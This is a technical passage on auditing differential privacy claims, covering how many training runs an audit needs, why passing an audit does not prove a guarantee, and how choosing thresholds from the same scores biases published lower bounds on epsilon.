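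When both counts are very low, the lower bound on epsilon can be zero however many runs the auditor has made. Suppose the attack produces 11 true positives and 1 false positive. The raw estimate of epsilon is ln 11, or 2.40. At 95% confidence, a count of 11 is compatible with an expected count as low as 5.49, and a count of 1 with one as high as 5.57. The true rates could therefore be equal, so the bound is zero. The number of runs, n, changes neither the estimate nor the bound, because dividing both counts or both limits by the same n leaves their ratio unchanged. With 12 true positives, the bound rises to only about 0.11. With 8 true positives and no false positives, the bound is zero, although the raw estimate is infinite.

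Modi and colleagues suggest that with δ = 10^(−5) the effect begins to disappear at around a million runs, when n × δ is comparable to 11. This seems too optimistic. They keep the number of true positives at 11, so the raw estimate shrinks because subtracting n × δ cancels most of them. Other counts can still give a large raw estimate and a corrected bound of zero. For example, 24 true positives and 1 false positive, with a million runs per dataset, give a raw estimate of ln(24 − 10), or 2.64, and the corrected bound is again zero.

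More runs help if the auditor keeps the threshold fixed. An attack that produced counts of 11 and 1 in 1,000 runs might produce 110 and 10 in 10,000. The raw estimate would still be 2.40, but the lower bound would rise from 0 to 1.59. The extra runs would not help if the auditor made the threshold so much stricter that the counts fell back to 11 and 1.

### Why attacks on DP-SGD stay far below the ceiling

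Low counts are hard to avoid with algorithms that add Gaussian noise, such as DP-SGD. For example, suppose a program releases a single number plus Gaussian noise and has an epsilon of exactly 1 at δ = 10^(−5). To observe that epsilon, an auditor needs a threshold so strict that the best possible attack has a TPR of 0.016% and an FPR of 0.0055%. In 100,000 runs per dataset, the attack would typically produce 16 true positives and 5 or 6 false positives, which give a lower bound of zero.

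Looser thresholds give larger counts but bring the TPR and FPR closer together. With 1,000 runs per dataset, the best threshold gives an expected bound of only about 0.12, although the ceiling is 5.60. No better attack exists for this program, so a weak attack does not explain the gap.

Nasr and colleagues similarly explain that the (ε, δ) guarantee concerns outcomes with a probability of around δ, so an auditor needs many runs to see such an outcome even once. When they audited DP-SGD in its worst case, the standard bound came close to the proved epsilon only after 100 million observations. Each observation was a single training step, which takes much less computation than a full run. When they used the known shape of Gaussian noise, they came close with 1,000 observations.

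The ceiling is therefore useful for ruling out audits that are too small, but it can be far above the result an audit achieves. Planning an audit has to start from the error rates of the attack it will use.

### Planning the number of runs

An audit with too few runs is likely to be inconclusive, and one with too many wastes computation. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, describe the choice as a standard problem of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real violation. Power depends on the number of runs and on the effect size, here the distance between the attack's true error rates and the limit set by the claimed guarantee. The required number of runs scales with the inverse square of that distance, so a violation half as large takes about four times as many runs. Auditors do not know the distance in advance, and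 according to Kutta and colleagues, many use a hundred or a thousand times more samples than necessary as a precaution.

A pilot gives a rough idea of the effect size. The plan can then proceed as follows.

1. Choose the epsilon to be detected. For a test of a guarantee, this is the claimed epsilon, and the lower bound has to exceed it. Check that the ceiling for an affordable number of runs is higher than this target.
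2. Run a pilot to choose the canary and the threshold and to estimate the attack's TPR and FPR. The pilot models do not count towards the audit.
3. Calculate ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) from the pilot's rates. The lower bound approaches this value as n grows. If it is below the target, more runs will not help, and the auditor needs a stronger attack.
4. For several values of n, multiply the rates by n to get the expected counts, and put these through the Clopper-Pearson procedure.
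5. Pick an n for which the bound would exceed the target in most audits, say 80%. A short simulation is enough for this. It draws pairs of binomial counts at the pilot's rates and records how often the resulting bound is high enough.

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a classifier of handwritten digits makes a good example, because their 100,000 runs per dataset pinned down its error rates: a TPR of 4.922% and an FPR of 0.174%, which give 3.34 in step 3. An auditor who knew these rates from a pilot could expect roughly the following at 95% confidence:

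| Runs per dataset | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | Lower bound on ε | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 1 | 1.08 | 4.91 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 2 | 1.62 | 5.60 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 3 | 2.21 | 6.29 |
| 5,000 | 246 | 9 | 2.54 | 7.21 |
| 10,000 | 492 | 17 | 2.81 | 7.90 |
| 100,000 | 4,922 | 174 | 3.17 | 10.21 |

If the claimed epsilon were 2, an audit with 2,000 runs per dataset would have only about a 70% chance of producing a bound above 2, even though the expected counts suggest that 2,000 runs are enough. Five false positives instead of three would lower the bound to 1.93, and five is unsurprising when the expected number is 3.5. With 2,500 runs per dataset, the chance of a bound above 2 rises to about 84%. The audit then requires training 5,000 models, whereas 60 could be enough with a perfect attack.

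The number of runs needed depends heavily on how close the claimed epsilon is to 3.34. For the developers' actual claim of 0.21, about 300 runs per dataset give an 80% chance of showing a violation. For a claim of 3, the auditor would need about 47,000 runs per dataset for the same chance. For a claim of 3.5, this attack would almost never show a violation, and more runs would only make false alarms rarer.

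Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 at 99% confidence. The calculation supports this. With 500 models on each dataset, the expected counts of 25 and 1 give a bound of 0.65 at that confidence level, and the chance that the bound exceeds 0.21 is close to 90%. They estimate that training the 1,000 models would take roughly 8 GPU hours, assuming two models a minute. At that speed, the 5,000 models needed for a claim of 2 would take about 42 GPU hours, and the 94,000 needed for a claim of 3 would take about 780. These figures may be too high, since they also report training over 250,000 models in 50 hours on eight GPUs, or about ten a minute on each GPU.

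An audit's budget needs to include the pilot, which can easily require more training runs than the audit itself. To find a good canary, Tramèr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with each of 25 candidate images, plus 1,000 models without a canary. They trained another 2,000 to set the threshold. This brought the total to 28,000 models before the audit began, although 1,000 could have been enough to refute the claim they were testing.

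A pilot's estimate of the FPR can also be inaccurate. With 1,000 canary-free models and a true FPR of 0.174%, the auditor would see about two false positives, a count consistent with true rates from 0.02% to 0.7%. If the FPR were twice 0.174%, claiming an epsilon of 2 would take almost 7,000 runs per dataset instead of 2,500. Choosing the threshold that looked best in the pilot makes an underestimate more likely. It is safer to estimate the rates on pilot models not used to choose the threshold, and to plan for an FPR somewhat above the estimate.

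The auditor does not have to divide the runs equally between models trained with and without the canary. The FPR usually contributes most of the uncertainty, so extra runs without the canary often raise the bound more than extra runs with it. With 200 models and a perfect attack, an equal division gives a bound of 3.28 at 95% confidence, while training 25 models with the canary and 175 without it gives 3.72. For the digit classifier, including the canary in a quarter of 5,000 models raises the bound by less than 0.1. The auditor has to fix both the total number of runs and their division before the audit.

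An auditor who fixes the total number of repetitions in advance will run more than necessary if the violation is larger than expected, and may end without a result if it is smaller. A pilot can't fully remove this problem. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) avoid fixing the total by using a sequential test, which lets the auditor check the evidence after each new output and stop once it is strong enough.

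## Why passing an audit does not prove the guarantee

More runs let an auditor measure an attack's TPR and FPR more precisely, and these rates give a lower bound on epsilon. If the bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, the claim is false, subject to the audit's error probability. Otherwise, the claim may be true or false. Differential privacy is a claim about every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so a single counterexample refutes it. An audit tests only one pair and one set of outputs (with its complement), and the true epsilon could come from a different pair or set.

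### An upper limit on one attack

Suppose an attack guesses "present" in 500 of 1,000 runs with the canary and in 500 of 1,000 runs without it. The lower bound on epsilon is zero. The auditor can also calculate an upper limit by reversing the roles of the confidence bounds. The highest plausible TPR is 53.1%, the lowest plausible FPR is 46.9%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.13. This limit applies only to this attack, so it does not show that epsilon is at most 0.13.

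The figure of 0.13 limits only how well this attack distinguishes these two datasets, so it does not prove the privacy guarantee. An auditor who ignored the output and guessed by tossing a coin would get about the same counts from any algorithm, including one that publishes its data unchanged.

Even a sensible attack can miss a violation. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, tested PrivDPR, a program that releases a synthetic version of a social network. Its developers claimed ε = 0.1 at δ = 10^(−5) for any change to one member's connections. One test compared a music-based network of 12,645 members with a copy in which the best-connected member had lost every connection. Using the total number of connections in the released networks, the auditors found a violation at 99% confidence. The largest number of connections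 held by any one member gave an inconclusive result, even though the auditors had removed the connections of the member with the most. Both statistics came from the same released networks, so an auditor who had used only the second would have missed the violation.

Trying more canaries and more statistics improves the odds of finding a violation, but an audit can only try a finite number. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their test with a mislabelled digit as the canary had failed to refute the claimed epsilon, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee covers all such images.

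### A leak that rarely happens

An auditor with the right pair of datasets and the best possible attack can still miss a violation. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe an algorithm called All or Nothing. It publishes its whole input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The output can contain the canary only if the canary was in the data, so with δ = 0 the true epsilon is infinite for every p above zero. An attack that guesses "present" only when the canary appears in the output has an FPR of 0 and a TPR of p.

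If p is 1/1,000, the probability that 500 runs with the canary produce no leak is 0.999^500, or 61%. So in most audits of this size, every output from the dataset with the canary is empty and the algorithm looks perfectly private.

With no false positives, the auditor must see the leak at least nine times before the standard 95% lower bound on epsilon rises above zero. On average, that takes 9,000 runs with the canary, and the calculation needs another 9,000 without it. The bound is then 0.11. For an 80% chance of seeing the leak at least nine times, the auditor needs about 11,400 runs per dataset. Even 100,000 runs per dataset, with the leak seen about 100 times, would give a bound of only 3.1 for an algorithm whose epsilon is infinite.

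| Probability of a leak | Chance that 500 runs with the canary miss it | Runs per dataset for nine expected sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 900,000 |

In most audits, a script reduces each output to a score and nobody looks at the output. Anyone who did look and saw the whole dataset in a single output would inspect the code immediately, whatever the bound.

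*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* notes that random sampling can miss rare failures, such as those with a probability of 0.01%, and Keinan and colleagues call this inevitable for any method with a limited number of runs. They also show that multi-run audits are asymptotically tight, meaning that for some pair of datasets and some attack, the lower bound approaches the true epsilon as the number of runs increases. But the auditor does not know which pair and attack achieve this, or how many runs would be enough.

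A positive δ changes what counts as a violation. If the claim allows δ = 10^(−5), a leak with probability 1/1,000 still violates it at every epsilon, because δ covers only a hundredth of that probability. But a leak with probability 10^(−5) is allowed, so observing one in an audit would not disprove the claim.

Leaks with a probability slightly above δ are the hardest to prove. A leak with probability 2 × 10^(−5), twice what the guarantee permits, appears about once in 50,000 runs. The auditor must subtract δ from the TPR, which cancels half of the sightings, so nine are no longer enough. The bound rises above zero only after about 26 sightings, which take about 1.3 million runs on each dataset.

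### A test that could also confirm privacy

These examples might only show that the standard audit is a poor test. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked what any test could achieve if it sees only an algorithm's outputs. Their tester may run the algorithm on datasets of its choice, and then it accepts or rejects the claimed guarantee. It also has a tolerance, α. The tester must meet two conditions:

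1. If the algorithm satisfies the guarantee, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
2. If the algorithm misses the guarantee by more than α, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The error α is in epsilon for pure differential privacy (δ = 0), and in δ at the claimed epsilon for approximate differential privacy (δ > 0). The test may accept or reject an algorithm that misses the guarantee by less than α. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote can make both kinds of error as rare as needed, so the exact value of 2/3 is not important.

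An ordinary audit ensures only the first condition, that a sound algorithm will rarely fail. A pass would be informative if the audit also met the second condition, but that requires a very large number of attack repetitions.

### Verifying is at least as hard as breaking

Suppose a tester exists that needs r runs on each dataset. Take any algorithm that misses the guarantee by more than α, and let D and D′ be the neighbouring datasets on which it violates the guarantee most. An attacker who receives r outputs, all from D or all from D′, can find out which dataset they came from as follows.

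1. The attacker runs the algorithm r times on D.
2. The attacker gives both batches to the tester, as though they were one algorithm's outputs on two neighbouring datasets.
3. If the mystery batch came from D, the two batches have the same distribution, as they would for a perfectly private algorithm, and the tester probably accepts. If it came from D′, the tester probably rejects.

So r outputs are enough to tell D from D′. This holds for every algorithm that fails the guarantee by more than α, including the hardest to attack, so a tester needs at least as many runs as the best attack on that algorithm. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that a guarantee that is easy to verify cannot be a strong one. Their theorem covers only algorithms that fail the guarantee, but if α is small, some of these fail it only narrowly, and algorithms that narrowly pass are unlikely to be much harder to attack.

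The All or Nothing algorithm illustrates the theorem. With p = 1/1,000, an attacker needs 406 outputs to name the right dataset with probability 2/3, so a tester needs at least 406 runs per dataset to reject the algorithm. With p = 1/1,000,000, the tester needs more than 405,000. Pure differential privacy forbids the leak at any p above zero, so no finite number of runs is enough for every p.

Gilbert and McMillan's proof of this impossibility shows that the difficulty also arises when the true epsilon is finite. They compare two algorithms that nearly always give the same common output and occasionally give a rare one. Suppose the claimed epsilon is 1. In the first algorithm, the rare output has a probability of e^(−11) on one dataset and e^(−10) on the other (about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 22,000). The ratio is e, so the claim is true. In the second algorithm, the probabilities are e^(−11)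 and e^(−20), the ratio is e^9, and the true epsilon is 9. By their formula, telling the two algorithms apart takes at least 540 runs per dataset. If the probabilities are instead e^(−21) and e^(−20) in the first algorithm, and e^(−21) and e^(−40) in the second, the second algorithm's true epsilon rises to 19, but the minimum also rises, to about 5.7 million runs per dataset, so the larger violation is much harder to detect.

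Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) reach a similar result for estimating epsilon in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*. For any precision and confidence, every estimator that always stops fails on some algorithm. This is because the rarity of the revealing outputs is unknown, so the estimator has no way to determine when it has taken enough samples. They add that the impossibility holds even for a procedure that only tries to disprove privacy. This is consistent with the audits that have refuted false claims, because an audit can catch a particular violation even though no procedure is guaranteed to catch them all.

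### The cost of verification

The table gives Gilbert and McMillan's bounds for one pair of neighbouring datasets, without constant factors. Here n is the number of outputs the algorithm can produce, and β is the smallest probability of any output on either dataset.

| Guarantee | What the tester knows about the algorithm | Runs needed per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (δ = 0) | Nothing | No finite number is enough |
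| Pure (δ = 0) | A claimed probability for every output | At least 1/(βα²); ln n/(α²β²) are enough |
| Approximate (δ > 0) | Nothing | At least 1/α², and almost n; n/α² are enough |
| Approximate (δ > 0) | A claimed probability for every output | √n/α² are enough |

The first row gives the impossibility result. In the second row, the algorithm's owner supplies a description, which the tester need not trust. The tester checks on paper that the described probabilities satisfy the guarantee, then checks that the algorithm's outputs match them. This works if no output is very rare, because a small mismatch in the probabilities then has little effect on their ratio. Randomised response, which flips an answer with a fixed probability, is one example. The upper bound grows a hundredfold whenever β falls to a tenth of its value, and if some output has probability zero, the impossibility result applies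 again. A less complete description may not help. For instance, knowing the average output on each dataset does not make pure differential privacy verifiable.

The third row is better than the first because a rare event can push a pure epsilon to infinity but can't change δ by much. If two algorithms' output probabilities differ by at most α over any set of outputs, their values of δ at a given epsilon differ by at most (1 + e^ε) × α. The tester behind the upper bound takes each possible output's frequency on one dataset and subtracts e^ε times its frequency on the other. It adds up the positive results and accepts if the total is below δ + α.

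Testing the guarantee is difficult because it takes so many runs. To detect a change of α in a probability, a tester needs about 1/α² runs. Even allowing an error as large as δ itself, that means 10 billion runs for δ = 10^(−5), and 10^16 for the 10^(−8) that Gilbert and McMillan consider typical. The number of runs also depends on n because the algorithm may produce a different output each time it leaks, and a tester that sees each of these outputs only once cannot tell which of them belong to which dataset.

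In the fourth row the tester again has a description, and checking a known distribution takes fewer samples than learning an unknown one. This replaces n with √n in the number of samples needed, but √n is still far too large for a trained model. Training a model with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible outputs. An auditor can bring n down to 2 by reducing every model to a guess of "present" or "absent". Roughly 1/α² runs can then determine whether the guarantee holds, but only for that way of guessing and one pair of datasets, which is the same limit an ordinary audit has.

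### Compromises that make verification possible

Gilbert and McMillan argue that either the verifier or the algorithm's owner has to compromise. The verifier can accept a weaker guarantee, which may fail on unlikely outputs and on a small share γ of randomly drawn datasets. This is the only guarantee they study that the verifier can check efficiently without any information about the algorithm. The verifier still needs to know roughly how the data are distributed, and δ and γ must not be too small. A δ of 1% lowers 1/δ² to 10,000, but it permits an algorithm that publishes everything in one run out of a hundred.

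An auditor can also assume that the algorithm's output probabilities vary smoothly over a bounded interval. Under that assumption, Gorla and colleagues prove that a histogram-based estimator can find epsilon to any chosen precision. But a provider who lies about epsilon can also lie about smoothness. If the estimate contradicts the claimed epsilon, at least one of the two claims is false, but if it agrees, either both are true or the provider has deceived the auditor. Gorla and colleagues offer a separate check on smoothness, which in their experiments works unless the true smoothness is close to the claimed one.

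The owner can also hand over the source code, which lets an analyst look for a rare branch instead of waiting for it to execute. In All or Nothing, the line that publishes the data is visible whatever p is. But no general method does this efficiently for all programs. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2023) covers programs with loops, random choices and only true-or-false variables. Deciding whether such a program satisfies given privacy parameters is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Approximating the parameters is also PSPACE-hard. According to *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), the problem remains intractable in a simpler setting, which *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (2019) covers.

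These worst-case results don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is private. The developer can write the proof together with the program, so a computer only has to check it. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes SampCert, a library built this way, with more than 12,000 lines of proof in the proof-checking language Lean. It includes code that draws discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise, with proofs that the noise has exactly the right distribution. Amazon Web Services uses this code in its differential privacy products. Such a proof can rule out even a rare failure inside the verified code, which no number of runs can do.

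A proof like this also has limits. SampCert calculates with exact fractions because floating-point approximations of noise have caused serious privacy breaches, and floating-point samplers remain a significant challenge for its methods. It assumes a stream of uniformly random bytes and does not yet rule out that an attacker could learn something from the program's running time. An earlier library in another proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, covers continuous noise but produces no runnable program. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) extends machine-checked proof to Rényi differential privacy, a variant that many privacy accountants use for DP-SGD.

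An outsider may also want evidence that the company ran the algorithm it described. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a system in which a company proves cryptographically that it trained a model with DP-SGD, without revealing the data or the model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses a protected area of the main processor to monitor training on ordinary graphics chips. Both methods guard against a dishonest or careless operator. But *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* points out that a cryptographic proof shows only that the computation matched its description. If the described algorithm adds too little noise for the claimed guarantee, the proof will still succeed.

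### What an audit adds to a proof

Most differentially private software has a proof for the algorithm but not for the code that implements it. Tramèr and colleagues found a mistake in the code of a digit classifier they audited. The code averaged the loss over each batch, so every example's gradient was already divided by the batch size before clipping. The developers divided by the batch size again when they calculated how much noise to add. The auditors knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

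*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reports 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries, most of them found with a test that doesn't count attack successes. The test runs a program on one dataset and records what each noise-adding step returns. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and forces those steps to return the recorded values. Everything outside the noise-adding steps should be identical in both runs, and the inputs to those steps should differ by no more than the program declares. In SmartNoise SDK, one function limited extreme values in the data but then calculated its result from the original data. A single pair of runs can reveal such a mistake, because the comparison doesn't depend on chance. However, a passing result covers only the datasets and code paths that the test used.

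D'Silva and colleagues describe auditing as a way to falsify privacy guarantees, used alongside formal analysis. Their audit of PrivDPR refuted a published guarantee with only 200 trials to choose the test and 200 new ones to run it. The audit needed no access to the program's internals, and it would have caught the violation whether the error was in the proof, the code or the settings.

A pass also provides some information if the audit had a good chance of catching a specific fault. An audit of the digit classifier with 500 runs per dataset would very probably have refuted the developers' claim. If it had found no violation, that would have been fair evidence against a bug of that size that affected that canary. Smaller bugs of the same kind can easily go undetected. Nasr and colleagues deliberately reduced the noise in DP-SGD while still claiming an epsilon of 1.27. Audits that calculated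 epsilon directly from the error rates found no violation, even when the noise was low enough to raise the correct upper bound to 2.17.

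## Choosing the threshold and the stopping point without bias

An audit can also report a violation that does not exist. At 95% confidence, this should happen in at most one audit in twenty. That limit holds only if the auditor chooses the threshold and decides when to stop training models without looking at the scores used for the bound. In published work, auditors have often ignored this requirement for thresholds. Modi and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues called their own way of selecting an attack "technically not valid" and added that it had become common.

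### Why the best of many thresholds is too high

An audit with 1,000 runs on each dataset produces 2,000 scores, and every score is a possible threshold. Once the models are trained, calculating a Clopper-Pearson bound at each threshold takes little compute. However, the stated confidence level does not apply to the highest of these bounds, because it assumes that the threshold was chosen in advance. At some thresholds, the attack happens to make fewer false positives or more true positives than its true rates imply, and a search for the highest bound favours those thresholds.

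If 20 bounds came from 20 independent audits, each with exactly a 5% chance of being too high, the highest would be too high 64% of the time. This happens less often when the bounds come from different thresholds on the same scores, because nearby thresholds share most of their counts, so their bounds rise and fall together.

Several papers have defended searching over thresholds by citing a result from Nasr and colleagues that every threshold gives the same lower bound on epsilon if an algorithm's error rates follow the trade-off curve of Gaussian noise. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true of the exact error rates but not of the observed ones. The result even weakens the case for searching, because if every threshold has the same true bound, one whose observed rates suggest a larger epsilon does so by chance.

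### A simulation with a known answer

To measure the bias, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits for which they knew the true privacy parameter. They drew each model's score from a Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 for models without the canary and mean μ for models with it. Comparing a score with a threshold is the best possible attack in this setting, so the true parameter is exactly μ, the single parameter of Gaussian differential privacy (GDP). They used μ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which at δ = 10^(−5) correspond to epsilons of about 2, 4.4, 10 and 24.

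The simulations covered 10,000 audits at 95% confidence for each μ and each of three audit sizes. In every audit, the highest bound over all thresholds was compared with μ. With a valid method, that bound would exceed μ in at most 5% of audits.

| True μ | 100 runs per dataset | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
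| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

In the worst case, 19.4% of the bounds were too high, almost four times the permitted share. An auditor with an attack this strong would flag a correct program as faulty in nearly one audit out of five.

More runs made the errors smaller but more frequent. A likely reason is that the sampling error and the Clopper-Pearson margin for it shrink together, so the bound at any single threshold is about as likely as before to be too high, while more thresholds far out in the tails have enough counts to give useful bounds. Each of those extra bounds is another chance to exceed μ.

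The error rates at 100 runs are low because the standard procedure bounds the TPR and the FPR separately, which makes it conservative. In every simulated setting, a threshold fixed in advance gave too high a bound in at most 0.29% of audits. At μ = 2 and 10,000 runs, searching for the best threshold raised the error rate from 0.24% to 19.4%.

With 100 runs, the slack was large enough to offset the bias, but an auditor cannot assume this holds for a real model. To check, the auditor would have to repeat the whole audit many times on an algorithm whose true epsilon is known. Raising the confidence level does not remove the problem. At 99% confidence, at most 1% of the bounds should be too high. The search stayed within that limit with 1,000 runs, but with 10,000 runs up to 3.0% of the bounds were too high.

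### Valid ways to choose a threshold

The simplest valid method is to fix the threshold before the audit, usually with the help of a pilot. Every audit run then counts towards the bound, and the standard formula needs no change. However, a threshold that suits the algorithm badly gives a low bound however many runs follow. An auditor who does not know the scale of the scores can fix a rank instead, for example by placing the threshold so that exactly 2 of the 100 canary-free scores lie above it. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the FPR is still valid, but the models with the canary should use different seeds from those without it. Otherwise, the threshold depends on the same randomness as the true positives.

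A held-out set serves the same purpose as a pilot. The auditor splits the finished runs at random, uses the held-out set to find the best threshold, and calculates the bound from only the remaining runs. This method requires no assumption about the scores, but it leaves fewer runs for the bound, and a small held-out set may produce a poor threshold.

With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor can use all the runs both to choose the threshold and to compute the bound. The auditor lists m thresholds in advance and divides the error probability α among them, so that each of the two Clopper-Pearson limits at each threshold gets α/(2m) instead of α/2. By the union bound, all the limits are then correct together with probability at least 1 − α, so the auditor may report the best of the m bounds. Adding thresholds makes the limits looser, even if most of the thresholds are nearly identical. *Sequential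 Membership Inference Attacks* uses pilot runs to choose a sensible grid of thresholds, then applies the correction over that grid.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every possible threshold at once, so the auditor needs no grid. It limits how far the observed distribution of n independent scores can stray from the true one at any point. With probability at least 1 − α/2, the true FPR at every threshold is at most

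observed FPR + √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

and the same margin applies to the false negative rate. At 95% confidence the margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 runs, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000.

The DKW margin is the same size at every error rate, so it matters little at 30% but can be much larger than an error rate of 1%. Even if none of 100 canary-free models exceeds the threshold, the upper limit on the FPR is 13.6% with DKW, compared with 3.6% with Clopper-Pearson. With DKW and the direct formula for epsilon, a perfect attack gives a lower bound on epsilon of at most 1.85 for 100 runs per dataset and 3.10 for 1,000, compared with the usual repetition ceilings of 3.28 and 5.60. Dorseuil and colleagues found that at very low or very high FPRs, the DKW limits were worse than the error rates of random guessing.

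K-fold selection is borrowed from cross-validation, and no earlier privacy audit is known to have used it. The auditor splits the runs into K equal parts, chooses a threshold using one part, and computes a bound at that threshold from the other K − 1. The auditor repeats this with each part in turn and reports the highest of the K bounds. Because the auditor picks among K results, each bound is computed with error probability α/K, where α is the error probability allowed overall. With K = 5 and 95% overall confidence, each bound uses 80% of the runs and is computed at 99% confidence.

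The next table compares how much these methods weaken the bound on epsilon for an attack with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2%. It assumes that each method selects the same threshold and that the counts divide as evenly as possible between the parts. All bounds are at 95% confidence and δ = 0.

| Method | 100 runs per dataset | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 1.46 | 2.49 | 2.83 |
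| Half of the runs held out | 0.91 | 2.28 | 2.77 |
| Bonferroni, 10 thresholds | 1.01 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 0.67 | 2.15 | 2.72 |
| K-fold, K = 5 | 1.08 | 2.28 | 2.76 |
| DKW | 0.53 | 1.74 | 2.44 |

With 10,000 runs, the method used to choose the threshold hardly matters, except that DKW gives a weaker bound. With 100 runs, every way of searching for a threshold weakens the bound considerably. The best option is then to take the threshold from a small pilot, if the pilot is good enough to find one, followed by K-fold or a short Bonferroni grid. DKW is a poor choice for small audits that depend on a low FPR.

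DKW does much better in audits that use the GDP conversion. This conversion assumes the Gaussian trade-off curve, so it can use thresholds where errors are common. Dorseuil and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, but they recommend K-fold as a default because it was the only one that ranked first or second in all their comparisons on trained models. The auditor has to pick the method before seeing the scores, since reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

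### Published bounds after correction

To measure how much the bias matters, Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced six published audits with 16 seeds each and recalculated the bounds with valid methods, changing only the final step from scores to bound. Five of the six papers had made a choice using the same scores that produced the bound, without correcting for it. The largest corrections were to the audit by Nasr and colleagues, who inserted artificial gradients and observed every training step of an image classifier. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* by Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), another of the six, used only the final model but started training from worst-case weights. In its reproduction, each bound came from 500 models per dataset.

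| Audit | Proved ε | Uncorrected bound | Best valid bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 (K-fold) | −93% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 (DKW) | −41% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 (DKW) | −21% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 (DKW) | −15% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 (DKW) | −74% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 2 | 1.52 | 1.01 (DKW) | −34% |
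| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 (DKW) | −21% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 (K-fold) | −12% |

None of these average bounds exceeds the proved epsilon, even without correction, which helps to explain why the bias went unnoticed for years. But the bias makes the privacy proof appear tighter. For proved epsilons of 4 and above, the uncorrected bounds of Nasr and colleagues reach 78% to 88% of the proved value, so a reader could conclude that there is little room for a better proof. The valid bounds reach only 46% to 75%, which leaves a gap more than twice as wide.

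The correction had the least effect for a small network trained on housing data, from *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025). The bound fell from 0.72 to 0.49 at a proved epsilon of 1, and by 5%, from 20.02 to 18.94, at a proved epsilon of 24.

Audits that train a single model with many canaries have the same weakness. The auditor guesses which canaries were in the data, starting with the clearest cases, and the bound depends on how many guesses to make. Both *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* and *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. In reproductions with 5,000 canaries, valid methods gave these bounds:

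| Proved ε | *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*: uncorrected → valid | Mahloujifar and colleagues: uncorrected → valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 → 0.36 | 0.70 → 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.13 → 0.85 | 1.44 → 1.06 |
| 4 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 2.69 → 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 → 3.09 | 5.18 → 4.39 |

The newer method kept its advantage after the correction. An auditor can validly choose the number of guesses by fixing it in advance, holding out half of the canaries, or using a Bonferroni correction or K-fold cross-validation. The DKW inequality does not apply, because canaries in the same model do not give independent scores. The preprint of *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* mentioned that lowering the confidence would solve the problem, but the published version left this out.

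Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate models, so their bounds were already valid. K-fold still raised them by 16% to 40%, for example from 0.37 to 0.52 at a proved epsilon of 2. Only part of this gain comes from using the runs more efficiently, and the rest comes from a better rule for choosing the threshold. Jagielski and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest ratio of observed TPR to observed FPR, which often has so few false positives that its confidence bound is poor. Choosing the threshold that maximised the Clopper-Pearson bound gave 0.46 even with an ordinary held-out set.

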